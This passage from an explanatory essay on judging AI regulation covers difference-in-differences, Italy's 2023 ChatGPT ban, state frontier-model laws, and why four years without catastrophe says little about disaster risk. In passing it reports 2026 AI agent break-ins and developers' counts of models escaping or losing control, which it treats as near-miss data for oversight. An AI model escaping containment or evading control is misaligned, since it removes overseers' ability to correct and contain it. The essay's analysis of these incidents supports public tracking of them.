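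If the American gap is real and AI caused it, that would still be consistent with the customer-support study, in which AI helped inexperienced workers most. Those workers already had jobs, and the same tool could make a beginner more productive while leading an employer to hire fewer beginners. If AI added $10 billion to an economy and cost young people $2 billion in wages, a cost-benefit test would show a gain of $8 billion, even if none of it reached young people who couldn't find a first job.

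None of the three state laws on frontier models addresses how AI's economic gains are shared. That is not surprising, because taxes, training and unemployment insurance are better ways to share gains than rules about testing models. But anyone who cites AI's economic benefits as evidence that governance serves the public also has to consider how governments distribute them.

### The missing comparison

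We can't know what a rule achieved because we can't see the same years without it. The best-known AI agent break-ins happened in the first year of SB 53, but models had also become much more capable in the meantime, so the timing doesn't show that the law caused them. A year without such break-ins wouldn't have proved that the law worked, either.

Comparing places can help show a restriction's effect. Imagine that Britain restricts an image generator and Ireland doesn't. Complaints in Britain fall from 100 per million users to 40, while in Ireland they fall from 100 to 70. The Irish figure suggests that British complaints would have fallen by 30 anyway, and that the restriction prevented another 30. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that complaints would have fallen equally in both countries without the restriction. It also goes wrong if British users pretend to be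 in Ireland.

In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways round the block. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and found that the effect varied with experience. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones completed fewer routine tasks.

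Rules for frontier models are much harder to study this way. A few companies sell the same models nearly everywhere and tend to follow the strictest rules in all their markets, so researchers have no unaffected place to use as a comparison. Researchers sometimes compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold instead, but Epoch AI estimated in May that only three models were above the American threshold, far too few for a statistical comparison. The companies' conduct is easier to observe. For instance, when New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect in January, officials could check whether developers report incidents faster than they did under California's 15-day limit.

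### Disasters that haven't happened

Nothing like the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier cost-benefit example has happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but this is very weak evidence about whether the yearly probability of such a disaster is 1% or 0.1%. If it were 1%, the chance of four years without one would be 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 99.6%. Someone who initially thought the two probabilities equally likely should now put the chance that the higher one is right at 49%, down from 50%.

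Even if the yearly probability of a disaster were 10%, four years would pass without one about two times in three. To rule out a yearly probability of 1% with the usual 95% confidence, we would need about 300 years without a disaster. The risk would also have to stay the same, which it won't because the models keep changing.

Aviation investigators study near misses because they happen more often than disasters. The 2026 agent incidents are useful in the same way, because they could show whether companies are getting better at containing their models. They can't give the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how many escapes it would take, on average, to produce one. If every developer used the same definition and published a yearly count of its losses of control, like the one OpenAI gave California, along with the number of tests it ran, the public could track the rate.
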